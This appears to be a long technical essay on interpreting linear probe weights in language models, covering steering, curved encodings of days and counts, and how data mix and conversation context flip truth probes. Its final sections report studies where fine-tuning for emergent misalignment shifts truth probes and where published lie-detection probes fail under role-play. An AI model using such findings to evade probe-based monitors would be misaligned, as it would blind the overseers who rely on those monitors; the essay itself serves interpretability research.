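The product w·a does not depend on the coordinates, because the changes in w and a cancel. TCAV needs a pattern for the same reason. The gradient of a network's output changes like a weight vector, so its product with a probe's weights would depend on the coordinates, while its product with an encoding direction does not. The conversion from filter to pattern is also consistent with this, because multiplying by Σ turns a vector that changes like weights into one that changes like activations.

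### When the network's own coordinates are special

There is a good argument for using a network's own coordinates, without mixing h₁ and h₂, if the network treats those coordinates differently from other directions. Researchers call such coordinates a privileged basis. Earlier studies disagree about how common privileged bases are. *Probing the Probes* cites several studies in which individual neurons often matched human concepts, and one by Szegedy and colleagues in which neurons were no easier to interpret than random directions. It also cites an argument by Elhage and colleagues that whether a network has a privileged basis depends on its architecture.

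In a layer that ends in a ReLU, the choice of coordinates matters because the ReLU sets negative coordinates to zero, and doing this to h₁ + h₂ is different from doing it to h₂. The scale of each coordinate is still arbitrary. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, but divides an unpenalised probe's weight on that neuron by 10. The sign of a probe weight therefore has a fixed meaning in such a layer, but its size and the cosines between weight vectors depend on these arbitrary scales unless the researcher standardises the activations.

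In the residual stream of a language model, by contrast, the choice of coordinates is nearly arbitrary. Layers read from the stream and write to it through matrices, which can absorb any rotation without changing the output, apart from some details of normalisation. Such a rotation changes a probe's individual weights but preserves the cosines between directions. Training may still favour some coordinates, since the massive activations described earlier kept appearing in a fixed coordinate, which would be unlikely if all directions were equivalent.

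A privileged basis would determine which coordinates to use, but the weight vector could still differ from the encoding direction. In the opening example, the weights are (1, −1) and the encoding direction is (1, 0) even if h₁ and h₂ are individual neurons.

### Adding a probe's weights to an activation

Researchers often test a probe by adding a multiple of w to the activations, as in the Othello experiments. This always raises the probe's score, because w·(h + tw) = w·h + t|w|², but it may also change other things. In the opening example, we can switch c from −1 to +1 without changing the noise e by adding (2, 0). Adding (1, −1) has the same effect on the probe's score, but it also lowers h₂, and therefore e, by 1.

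Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call this addition a type mismatch and propose an alternative for the last step of a language model. There, every possible next token y has a fixed output vector g_y, and the model gives it a probability proportional to exp(h·g_y). If we change coordinates to Ah, the output vectors have to change to (A⁻¹)ᵀg_y to keep the probabilities the same. They are therefore the same kind of object as probe weights. So is their average under the model's current probabilities,

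φ(h) = Σ_y P(y | h) g_y (here Σ_y is a sum over tokens).

Park and colleagues add the probe's weights w to this average. Their method, dual steering, starts from an activation h₀ and searches for an activation h_t that satisfies φ(h_t) = φ(h₀) + tw.

Their theorem justifies this choice. Suppose that, among all activations with a given probe score, w·h = k, there is one whose token probabilities are closest to the original ones in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Then that activation satisfies the dual steering equation. This is because the divergence from the original distribution has gradient φ(h) − φ(h₀) with respect to h. At the minimum, this gradient must be perpendicular to the plane w·h = k, so it is a multiple of w. Ordinary steering solves the same problem using straight-line distance between activations instead of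 the divergence.

The theorem also gives conditions under which dual steering changes other concepts as little as possible. Suppose the concept is male versus female. Some tokens form pairs, such as "father" and "mother", and others, such as "friend", are neutral. The first condition is that the probability of each paired token is the probability of its gender times the probability of its pair. The second is that the probe gives the exact probability of the concept at every activation. The divergence then splits into a part for gender and a part for everything else. The gender part is constant on the plane, so dual steering minimises the other part.

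A model with three tokens shows the difference. Let the output vectors be (−1, 1) for "father", (0, 1) for "mother" and (0, 0) for "friend". The log-odds of "mother" against "father" are h₁, so the exact probe has weights (1, 0). Starting from h = (0, 0), we steer until "mother" is nine times as likely as "father":

| Activation | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: (0, 0) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
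| Ordinary steering: (2.20, 0) | 5% | 47% | 47% |
| Dual steering: (2.20, 0.59) | 7% | 60% | 33% |

Ordinary steering shifts probability to "friend", a word unrelated to gender. Dual steering avoids this by also changing h₂, which has zero weight in the probe.

In a real model, φ(h) cannot take every value, because it is a weighted average of the output vectors. Park and colleagues therefore move in small steps Δh that solve Cov(g | h)Δh = εw, where Cov(g | h) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors under the current probabilities. When a few tokens have nearly all the probability, this equation may have no solution, so they add 0.005 times the identity matrix to the covariance. This makes the result depend somewhat on the coordinates, as a ridge penalty does.

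They tested the method on Google's language model Gemma-3-4B, with concepts such as verb tense and English versus French. They also tested it on Meta's MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images, using image vectors in place of token vectors. Both kinds of steering brought the probability of the target concept close to 1. Dual steering better preserved the total probability of the paired outputs, the distribution of everything unrelated to the concept, and the ranking within that distribution.

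In one example, Gemma's likely next word was a verb such as "maintain" or "operate". Dual steering towards the third person moved the probability to "maintains" and "operates", while ordinary steering moved much of it to the word "to" partway through. Ordinary steering of MetaCLIP-2 from cat to dog passed through a stage where the best match was a picture of both animals.

The "probes" in these experiments were differences of means, taken either between activations h or between the averages φ(h), not fitted logistic weights. With differences between activations, ordinary steering also preserved the unrelated probabilities well for several concepts, although it still disturbed their ranking. The type argument may explain the preservation, since a difference between activations is an encoding direction and can be added to an activation without a mismatch.

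Assuming that the probe is exact is a strong assumption. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a probe trained on finite data may fail once steering moves the activations away from its training distribution, although dual steering still did better in their experiments when this happened. Dual steering also needs the output vectors of a softmax layer. Most researchers probe and steer intermediate layers, which have no such vectors of their own, and it is still unclear how the geometry of the last layer carries over to them.

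## Concepts encoded on intervals, circles and curves

The earlier examples used invented curved relations, but researchers have also found curved encodings in trained networks. Several have shapes simple enough that we can derive a linear probe's weights by hand. The derivations below use idealised versions of those shapes and, like the earlier derivations, are not published results.

### A concept in the middle of an axis

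In 2026 BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, set a puzzle about a small text classifier. The classifier turns a text into a list of 384 numbers, passes the list through five layers, and answers eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text mentions food or a country. It gets more than 95% of the answers right. The task was to find the one property that the second layer, which has 64 activations, does not encode linearly.

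Linear probes separated seven of the eight properties almost perfectly, but for the eighth, "country", one solver's probe had an AUC of 0.487. (AUC is the chance that a random "yes" input scores higher than a random "no" input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) A small neural network fitted to the same activations reached 0.987, so the layer did contain the information.

The layer stores country on the same axis as food. Texts that mention food lie on one side of zero and the rest lie on the other. On both sides, texts that mention a country lie closer to zero. The squared position predicts country with an AUC of 0.976. The two labels were almost exactly independent in the data, so this result did not rely on a correlation between food and country. Another solver found that moving an activation along a single dimension of this layer flipped the network's answers, so later layers use the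 encoding. Because the network was published as a puzzle, it is evidence that such an encoding can work, but not of how common it is.

For the calculation, let T be a standard normal activation and let c = 1 when T lies between a and b. This concept is the difference between two threshold concepts, one that switches on at a and one that switches on at b. As shown earlier, the weight for a threshold is the normal density φ at that point, so

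w = φ(a) − φ(b).

For the band from −1 to 1, the weight is 0. For the band from 0 to 1, it is 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16, and the probe accounts for only 11% of the concept's variance, even though T completely determines the concept. The sign of the weight shows only whether the midpoint of the band is above the average activation (positive) or below it (negative).

Adding T² to the probe lets a cutoff on its output classify every input correctly for the band from −1 to 1. The weight on T² is −0.24.

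### Size as a code

A more elaborate code appears in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a single running state. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat up to nine random symbols. They expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace of the state.

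In networks with 512 and 1,024 units, swapping the subspace for one position changed the output as predicted in 91% and 100% of tests. The same intervention never worked in networks with 48 and 64 units, although they still repeated at least 95% of sequences without error.

The small networks store a sequence by adding its symbols' vectors together. A symbol's vector has the same direction wherever the symbol occurs, and its size marks the symbol's position. To test this, the researchers learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position, then replaced one symbol with another by adding the scaled difference of their vectors. This produced the intended sequence in 83% and 87% of tests on the two smallest networks. They call the code an onion because the network outputs the symbol with the largest vector, removes that vector from the state, and can then read the next symbol.

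A single activation is enough to show what a linear probe makes of this. Let x₁ and x₂ each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let

h = x₁ + 0.1x₂.

The four possible values of h are −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1, so h determines both symbols. A probe for x₁ has a weight of 0.99 and explains 99% of the variance, while a probe for x₂ has a weight of 0.099 and explains 1%. We can recover x₂ by taking x₁ from the sign of h, subtracting it from h, and multiplying the remainder by 10, which is about a hundred times the probe's weight. The probe's weight is small because 89% of the slope-averaging weight falls between −0.9 and 0.9, where the interpolated slope is −1.1. The other 11% falls on either side of this gap, where the slope is 10.

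A more flexible probe may not help. In the 64-unit networks, neural-network probes that had to predict the whole sequence at once also failed, and only probes that removed one symbol at a time succeeded. Csordás and colleagues found that the smallest networks relied on this code alone, but they did not test whether it occurs in transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

### Days and months on a circle

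In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched language models for features that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and grouped similar directions together. In GPT-2, the groups for days, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

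To test whether models use these circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On the same task with months, they got 125 and 143 out of 144, respectively. The researchers then moved the activation at the day's name to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation vector from a prompt with the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of the 49 day questions right, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it.

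Now let h = (cos a, sin a), with a spread evenly around the circle, and let the concept be the angle a itself, from 0 to 2π. The probe's weights are (0, −2), and it explains 61% of the variance in the angle. Its prediction, π − 2 sin a, decreases over half of the circle, even though the angle increases all the way around except where it jumps from 2π back to 0.

The weight vector comes entirely from the point where the label jumps from 2π back to 0. Integration by parts splits the covariance of h and c into a contribution from the label's steady rise and a contribution from this jump. The steady rise contributes the average of a vector that turns once around the circle, which is zero. The jump contributes (0, −1), and dividing by the variance of each activation, 1/2, gives the weights (0, −2).

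The researcher chooses where on the circle the labels start. If they start at an angle s instead of 0, the weights become (2 sin s, −2 cos s), so starting halfway round reverses the vector. The weights also depend on the starting point when the concept is seven evenly spaced days. If Monday is at angle 0 and the days are numbered from 0 to 6, the weights are (−1, −2.08), with an R² of 0.66. Numbering from Sunday instead turns the vector by 51°, so two researchers who probed the same activations for "day of the week" under these two conventions would get weight vectors with a cosine similarity of only 0.62.

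Engels and colleagues avoided this by fitting probes to the cosine and sine of the angle instead of the angle. In the idealised circle, the weights for these two targets are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both fits are perfect. Changing where the angle starts rotates the two vectors within the plane they span. The two predictions together determine the angle.

The researcher still has to know the period. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B encodes months on a circle but does not use that circle to add them. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from such prompts into ordinary addition prompts, the model output the sum, or the sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases.

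The sum appears at the last token around layer 18, but probes for the circle of months do not work reliably there until layers 22 to 25. Sine and cosine probes with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 work in the middle layers. Feucht and colleagues fitted these probes to ordinary sums and then used them to change the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, although they had to enlarge the features tenfold. Probes with only a period of 12 would have missed the sum. These results are compatible with the earlier experiment because it intervened at the name of the day or month, which is an input to the addition.

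### A character count on a twisting curve

A language model continuing a text with a fixed line width has to track how many characters the current line already contains. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. A linear probe on the activations after an early layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which would normally count as good evidence of a linear encoding.

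But when they averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a curve that twists through six dimensions, which capture 95% of their variance. Deleting these dimensions greatly changed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the true count's average with another count's average within these dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports a similar curve in a small transformer trained to predict line breaks. In that model, deleting the subspace that encodes the count has no effect early in training but does increasing harm as the curve forms.

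A simple curve shows that an R² this high is compatible with badly misleading weights. Let u be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let

h = (u, u³) and c = u⁵.

The two activations and the concept all increase with u. The probe's weights are −5/21 on h₁ and 10/9 on h₂, and its R² is 0.984. The negative weight corrects for u⁵ being flatter than u³ near zero. It overcorrects slightly, so the probe's prediction falls as u rises for the 27% of inputs closest to zero.

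Angles between weight vectors are also hard to interpret when a concept is encoded on a curve. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a separate logistic probe for each of the 150 counts. The cosine between two probes' weight vectors was positive for neighbouring counts, negative for counts further apart, and positive again for counts even further apart.

They reproduced this pattern with a toy model that maps many points on a circle into five dimensions. If the five components have equal size, the cosine between points an angle d apart is (1 + 2 cos d + 2 cos 2d)/5. It falls from 1 to −0.25 at about 104°, then rises to 0.20 on the opposite side of the circle. A negative cosine between the probes for two counts can therefore come from packing many values into few dimensions, so it does not show that the model treats the two counts as opposites.

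### Activations that the network never produces

In the example with u and u³, each activation determines the other, so the conditional variance V of h₁ given h₂ is zero. The averaged slopes drop out of Kunievsky's decomposition, and the weight on h₁ is entirely misspecification bias. The linearity gap of h₁ is u − 1.4u³. Its variance is 0.0533 and its covariance with the concept is −0.0127, which gives the weight of −5/21. The weight of 10/9 on h₂ is also entirely bias.

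Along the curve, h₁ and h₂ always change together, so there is no slope with respect to h₁ alone for the probe to recover. At every activation on the curve, c equals h₁⁵, but it also equals h₁²h₂ and h₂^(5/3). At u = 0.5, the slopes of these three functions with respect to h₁, with h₂ held fixed, are 0.31, 0.125 and 0. No amount of data can determine which function is right, because they differ only at activations that never occur. The data do determine how fast c changes with u along the curve, which is 5u⁴.

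If h₁ also contains independent noise with variance 0.001, its slope becomes well defined and is exactly 0, because u can still be recovered from h₂. The probe weight barely changes, from −0.238 to −0.234, so it does not match this slope.

Layers in real networks encode much besides the concept, so V is rarely exactly zero when a probe uses thousands of activations. However, the variation that keeps V above zero may be unrelated to the concept. The problem is worst when researchers first reduce the activations to the few dimensions that encode the concept. Engels and colleagues did this with five principal components, but they did not interpret the individual weights.

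The circle is a borderline case. Fixing h₂ leaves two possible points, one on the left and one on the right, so V is not zero. The average of h₁ at each h₂ is zero, so there is no linearity gap. The weights (0, −2) are therefore true averages of slopes, but each slope is measured along a straight line through the inside of the circle, where there are no activations.

With seven days, a small rotation can change even this classification. The seven sines are all different, so h₂ identifies the day, and the weight of −1 on h₁ is pure bias. Six of the seven cosines form equal pairs, so the weight of −2.08 on h₂ is an average of slopes. Rotating the heptagon by one degree makes all the cosines different, so both weights become pure bias, although the probe's predictions stay the same and its weights hardly change.

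Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted smooth curves through the average activations for days, months, letters and ages in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. They then moved activations from one value to another, either along the curve or in a straight line that left it. When they followed the curve, the model's answer passed through the intermediate values in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. The straight line made probability jump between values that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any single value of the concept.

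The points on the curve between the averages may not represent anything either. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle moved the prediction by one to two hours.

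In web text, the preceding words shift the activations for all seven days together. After removing this common shift, Gupta and colleagues found seven separate clusters with little between them. When they moved activations around the circle at layer 2, the model's behaviour changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. They had to intervene in a late layer, close to the output, to see the smooth changes that Wurgaft and colleagues reported. Days are discrete, so these results may not carry over to continuous concepts such as colour, which Gupta and colleagues leave for future work. But for days, even a slope measured along the circle mostly interpolates between clusters, like the slope between two clusters on a single activation.

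### Why linear probes often succeed on curves

Curvature makes individual weights hard to interpret, but it helps linear probes predict. If a network encoded the character count on a straight line, a linear probe could detect "more than 40 characters" but not "between 40 and 50". On a suitably curved path, it could detect that range too, because a single hyperplane can separate it from all other counts. Similarly, if the days of the week lie in order on a circle, a straight line can separate any run of consecutive days, such as the weekend, from the rest, but it cannot separate Tuesday and Friday from the other days.

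Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, generalise this point. If a concept is encoded along a suitable curve on a sphere in p + 2 dimensions, a weighted sum of the activations can recover any polynomial in the concept of degree up to p. Since the input to each layer of a network consists largely of weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, they propose that networks use curved encodings because these let later layers compute more functions of the concept. Gurnee and colleagues add that 150 counts on a straight line would have to be either very close together or spread over an enormous range, while a curve can keep them apart at similar distances from the origin.

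Curves can also arise from the statistics of text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the time between them. It proves that, as a result, simple word-embedding models, which learn only from such co-occurrences, place the months at coordinates that are sines and cosines of the time of year. Historical years form an open curve whose coordinates are also waves. Linear probes can read the year from these coordinates, more precisely with each additional frequency.

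In a simplified example where u is spread evenly between −1 and 1, a linear probe that predicts u from the single activation sin(πu/2) has an R² of 0.986. Adding sin(3πu/2) as a second activation raises the R² to 0.998.

An ordinary probe for a concept's numerical value can therefore be close to the best available. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, tested this by searching over smooth functions of the concept for those that a weighted sum of the activations predicts best. The data were Llama 2-7b activations for 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. In every layer, the best-predicted function of the release date was almost exactly the year itself.

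Other functions, including ones that roughly pick out single decades, were also readable, but with R² values of only 0.34 to 0.44. For places in the United States, the best function was more readable than either latitude or longitude. Modell also found that adding vectors from the fitted release-date curve could move the model's answers towards a chosen year, so the model uses at least part of what the method found.

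The extra dimensions that improve prediction also make each activation easier to determine from the others, which is the condition under which its weight loses its meaning as a slope. Extending the earlier curve shows both effects:

| Concept | Activations in the probe | Probe weights | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| u⁵ | u, u³ | −0.24, 1.11 | 0.984 |
| u⁷ | u, u³ | −0.30, 1.06 | 0.941 |
| u⁷ | u, u³, u⁵ | 0.08, −0.73, 1.62 | 0.999 |

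Adding u⁵ as an input to the probe for u⁷ removes almost all of the remaining error and flips the signs of both existing weights, even though every activation and concept in the table increases with u.

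## Why there is no fixed population behind a probe

Every example so far began by stating a distribution of inputs, such as a normally distributed activation or days spaced evenly around a circle. A real probing study has no such distribution to start from because the researchers write the prompts themselves, whereas in ordinary regression the population usually exists before anyone fits a model.

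### What regression theory takes as given

Buja and colleagues define a population as a joint distribution of the regressors and the outcome, and treat the data as independent random draws from it. In a study of schooling and wages, the population might be all adults in one country in one year. That joint distribution determines the average wage at each level of schooling, f, and how common each level is. The regression coefficients depend on both.

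If f is linear, every distribution of schooling gives the same line. Statisticians have long used this fact to justify treating the regressors as fixed numbers. Buja and colleagues show that, among populations that share the same f, the coefficients depend on the distribution of the regressors if and only if f is nonlinear, so this justification requires f to be linear. They cite a 1980 article by the econometrician Halbert White for the same point.

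When all the inputs lie close to one activation, any smooth f is nearly linear over them, so the weight vector is close to the gradient of f at that activation. If the inputs lie close to a different activation, the weight vector is close to the gradient there instead, and only a linear function has the same gradient everywhere.

If c = t² and the activation t is spread evenly over an interval, the least-squares weight is the sum of the two endpoints, which is also the slope of t² at the midpoint. The weight is 1 on [0, 1], −1 on [−1, 0], and 0 on [−1, 1]. A line accounts for 94% of the variance of c on either half and none on the whole interval. Two researchers who sampled different halves would correctly report strong, almost linear effects with opposite signs for their own data.

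Logistic probes have the same problem. *Models as Approximations II* defines a regression of any type as misspecified when what it estimates depends on the regressor distribution. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) adds that the effects are larger and harder to notice with several regressors. Buja and colleagues call them "virtually undiagnosable" when studies report only summary statistics for each regressor separately.

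### How a probe's data differ from a survey

Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities all follow one template. They are not a random sample from a wider population of statements, and nothing outside the study determines what share of them should be false, negated, or in Spanish. Researchers also choose the regressors in designed experiments, such as the doses in a drug trial, but they measure the outcome in the patients. A researcher who writes a prompt for a probe usually chooses its label too.

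The label is therefore almost free of noise. Adults with the same schooling earn different wages, and f averages over them. A frozen network, by contrast, produces the same activation vector whenever it reads the same prompt, and different prompts hardly ever produce exactly the same vector. In a given dataset, f(h) is then just the label of the one prompt that produced h. At a new activation the data leave f open, and any estimate depends on how the researcher smooths. Copying the nearest label gives 0 or 1, averaging the ten nearest might give 0.7, and a fitted line might give 1.2. Least squares needs no smoothing to produce w, but reading w as an average of slopes does, because different ways of smoothing give different slopes. (Some curved encodings, as shown earlier, leave the slopes undetermined even with unlimited data.)

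When f is nonlinear, the fitted weight varies between samples even if the labels have no noise, because the slope of the best-fitting line depends on which inputs were drawn. If f were linear, two noise-free points would recover the weight exactly. For example, when a researcher draws 100 values of t at random from [−1, 1] and labels each exactly t², the fitted weight has a standard deviation of about 0.065 across samples. The textbook standard error assumes that f is linear and gives 0.052. White's "sandwich" formula, which Buja and colleagues recommend in such cases, gives the right figure in large samples.

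The main difference from survey data is that the same meaning can produce different activations. A person's years of schooling do not depend on the previous survey question, but the activation vector for "Paris is in France" depends on all the text before it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) fitted truth probes to plain statements in Llama 3.3 70B, then tested them on held-out statements inside the model's chat format. At layer 56 the probe still ranked true statements above false ones with an AUC of 0.92, but at layers 24 to 30 it did no better than chance, although the kind of statement and the labelling were the same.

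A short instruction can have a similar effect. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) compared probes on bare statements with probes on the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two weight vectors were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers. Weight vectors for differently worded questions were closely aligned with one another.

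As shown earlier, probe weights can turn while the encoding direction stays the same. *How Context Shapes Truth*, by Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, studies the separation between true and false activations, which is closer to an encoding direction. Across four models, adding context turned this separation by roughly a right angle in early layers and much less in middle layers. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that truth directions carry over between short conversations but poorly to longer ones.

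Further training changes the activations too. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on harmful medical advice, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The cosine similarity between truth probes fitted before and after this training was about 0.58. It averaged 0.40 after intensive training to give a model a historical character. Lighter fine-tuning on the same characters changed the probes less, with a cosine similarity of 0.82 in one analysis and about 0.97 in another. Refitting the probes therefore does not explain the larger changes by itself.

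### Class balance and the mix of other attributes

The mildest change to a population alters only the share of "yes" examples, π, and leaves the distribution of activations within each class as it was. By Bayes' rule,

log[f(h)/(1 − f(h))] = log[p(h | yes)/p(h | no)] + log[π/(1 − π)].

Only the last term depends on π. If a logistic probe is correctly specified, the left side equals b + w·h, so raising π from 50% to 90% adds log 9, or about 2.20, to the constant b and does not change the weights w.

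A least-squares probe is less stable than a logistic probe when the class balance changes. In the earlier example with normal clusters at +1 and −1 on two activations, the logistic weights are 2 and 2 at any class balance. The least-squares weights fall from 0.167 each when the classes are balanced to 0.105 each when one class makes up 90% of the examples. Their direction stays the same because the clusters have the same covariance matrix. With unequal covariance matrices, the direction could change as well, and the logistic model would no longer be correctly specified.

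Changing the mix of some other attribute can do much more. Let a and b be two independent activations that are each +1 or −1, let a be +1 half the time, and let c = ab. The weight on a is

Cov(ab, a)/Var(a) = E[a²b] − E[ab]E[a] = E[b],

because a² is always 1 and a averages zero. The weight on b is zero. If b is +1 for 90% of inputs, the weight on a is 0.8. It falls to 0 when b is +1 for half of them, and to −0.8 when b is +1 for only 10%.

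Throughout, f(a, b) = ab and exactly half the labels are +1, so neither f nor the class balance can explain the reversal. A logistic probe shows the same reversal, with weights of 2.20, 0 and −2.20. The probe fitted when b is usually +1 classifies 90% of its own population correctly, but only 10% of the population where b is usually −1.

If the layer had a third activation equal to ab, f would be linear in the activations. The probe would then give that activation a weight of 1 and the others 0, whatever the mix of training inputs, as long as both values of b occurred. But if every training input had b = +1, the third activation would always equal a, and the data would not determine how to divide the weight between the two.

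### Truth and negation

Negated sentences are a real example of the product. Let a be +1 if a statement would be true without the word "not" and −1 otherwise, let b be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, and let c be the truth of the statement as written, coded the same way as a. Then c = ab. "Paris is not in Australia" has a = −1 and b = −1, so c = +1. In a dataset of only affirmative statements, a and c are the same.

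Earlier studies had found that truth probes fitted to such datasets can fail on negated statements. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explained this failure with two directions in activation space. True and false statements separate in the same order along a general truth direction, whether or not they are negated. They also separate along a polarity direction, but the order reverses for negated statements. In the notation here, c moves activations along the general direction and a moves them along the polarity direction. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) uses the same two-by-two design of truth and negation in small language models.

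A simplified model shows how the mix of sentences sets the weights. Let h₁ = c + e₁ and h₂ = 2a + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent noise with variance 1, so that the polarity code is the larger of the two. A least-squares probe for c then gives:

| Affirmative share of training data | Weight on h₁ | Weight on h₂ | Mean score, true affirmative statements | Mean score, true negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
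| 100% | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.83 | −0.50 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.76 | −0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.33 | −0.22 | −0.10 | 0.76 |

False statements get the same scores with the opposite sign, so a negative entry means that the probe ranks false statements of that kind above true ones. It still ranks false negated statements above true ones when 10% of the training data is negated. In every row, half the statements are true and each activation on its own has the same distribution. Only the correlation between the activations changes, and summary statistics computed separately for each activation cannot show that.

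Unlike in the pure product, f itself changes here. The activations do not show whether a sentence contains "not", so a high h₂ is evidence of truth among affirmative statements and of falsehood among negated ones. How strongly it indicates truth overall depends on how common each kind is.

Poulis and colleagues found the reversal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, probes fitted to affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUC on negated statements was close to 0, so they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. In the middle layers, the general direction came to account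 for more of the variance than the polarity direction, and the probes worked on negated statements too.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing more than a universal property of truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. The layer results suggest that success also depends on which layer the researcher probes.

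The obvious remedy is to add negated statements to the training data, and Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their opposites improved generalisation. But researchers have to know that negation matters before they can do this. In the same study, probes that learned to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at detecting truth on datasets where true statements tended to be less likely.

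### A conversation can reverse a factuality probe

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and made "yes" the factual answer to half of them. They gave the model each question twice, once with each answer, and recorded the activations at the answer word. They then trained a regularised logistic probe on these activations to distinguish factual from non-factual answers.

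They summarised the results with a margin score. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score (its log-odds) for the non-factual answer from its score for the factual answer, then summed the differences. A positive total means the probe mostly ranks the answers correctly, and a negative total means the opposite. The subtraction removes any shift that affects both answers equally, including a change in the probe's constant, so an overall bias towards "factual" or "non-factual" cannot make the margin negative.

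In an empty context, the margin was clearly positive on held-out questions. The researchers then preceded each question with a short exchange in which the user declares "opposite day" and the model answers two example questions incorrectly. The margin shrank after the declaration and turned negative after the examples. A probe for ethical versus unethical answers also reversed.

The simplest explanation is that the probe had learned to detect the answer the model is supposed to give. In an empty context, this is also the factual answer, just as a and c coincide for affirmative statements. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the training questions and refitted the probe, so that only a direction consistent across both contexts could fit the labels well.

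They tested the new probe on two longer conversations. One is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same throughout on general science questions, but it became negative on questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?"

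Gemma's own answers changed similarly. It answered 99% of the general questions correctly in an empty context and 95% after either conversation. Its accuracy fell from 86% to 36% on the consciousness questions and from 78% to zero on the chakra questions.

Gemma had not written these conversations, but the one about consciousness gave similar results when repeated with Gemma's own replies. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was being argued. Science-fiction stories the model told at the user's request had much weaker effects, even one about a conscious language model. Lampinen and colleagues take this to mean that the activations follow the role the model is playing and doubt that its underlying knowledge changes.

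The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion one. The study covers few conversations, and the "factual" answers about consciousness are open to dispute. The researchers included the chakra questions because they are less ambiguous.

### Did f change, or did the probe follow something else?

A reversed margin has two possible explanations. The layer may still have a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers in every context, while the probe relies on a direction that tracks something else, such as whether an answer fits the current role. Or there may be no such direction, and activations that occurred with factual answers in an empty context occur with non-factual ones later. The average label at the same h would then differ between contexts, so f would have changed.

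Refitting with opposite-day prompts stops the probe from relying on anything that reverses on opposite day, but it leaves the question open because the training data still contain no long conversation in which the model adopts an unusual view. Whatever changes in such a conversation may have been constant in the training data, as b was in a dataset of affirmative statements.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* that many lie-detection probes follow something other than lying. They asked models to answer as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or one of 13 other characters with false beliefs. They then placed true and false answers after the same character description, so that the description alone could not distinguish them. In Llama 3.3 70B, a published probe that reads the model's reply to the follow-up question "Did you lie?"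 had an AUC of 0.90 when only the false answers came with the character description. Its AUC fell to 0.33 when the true answers came with it too.

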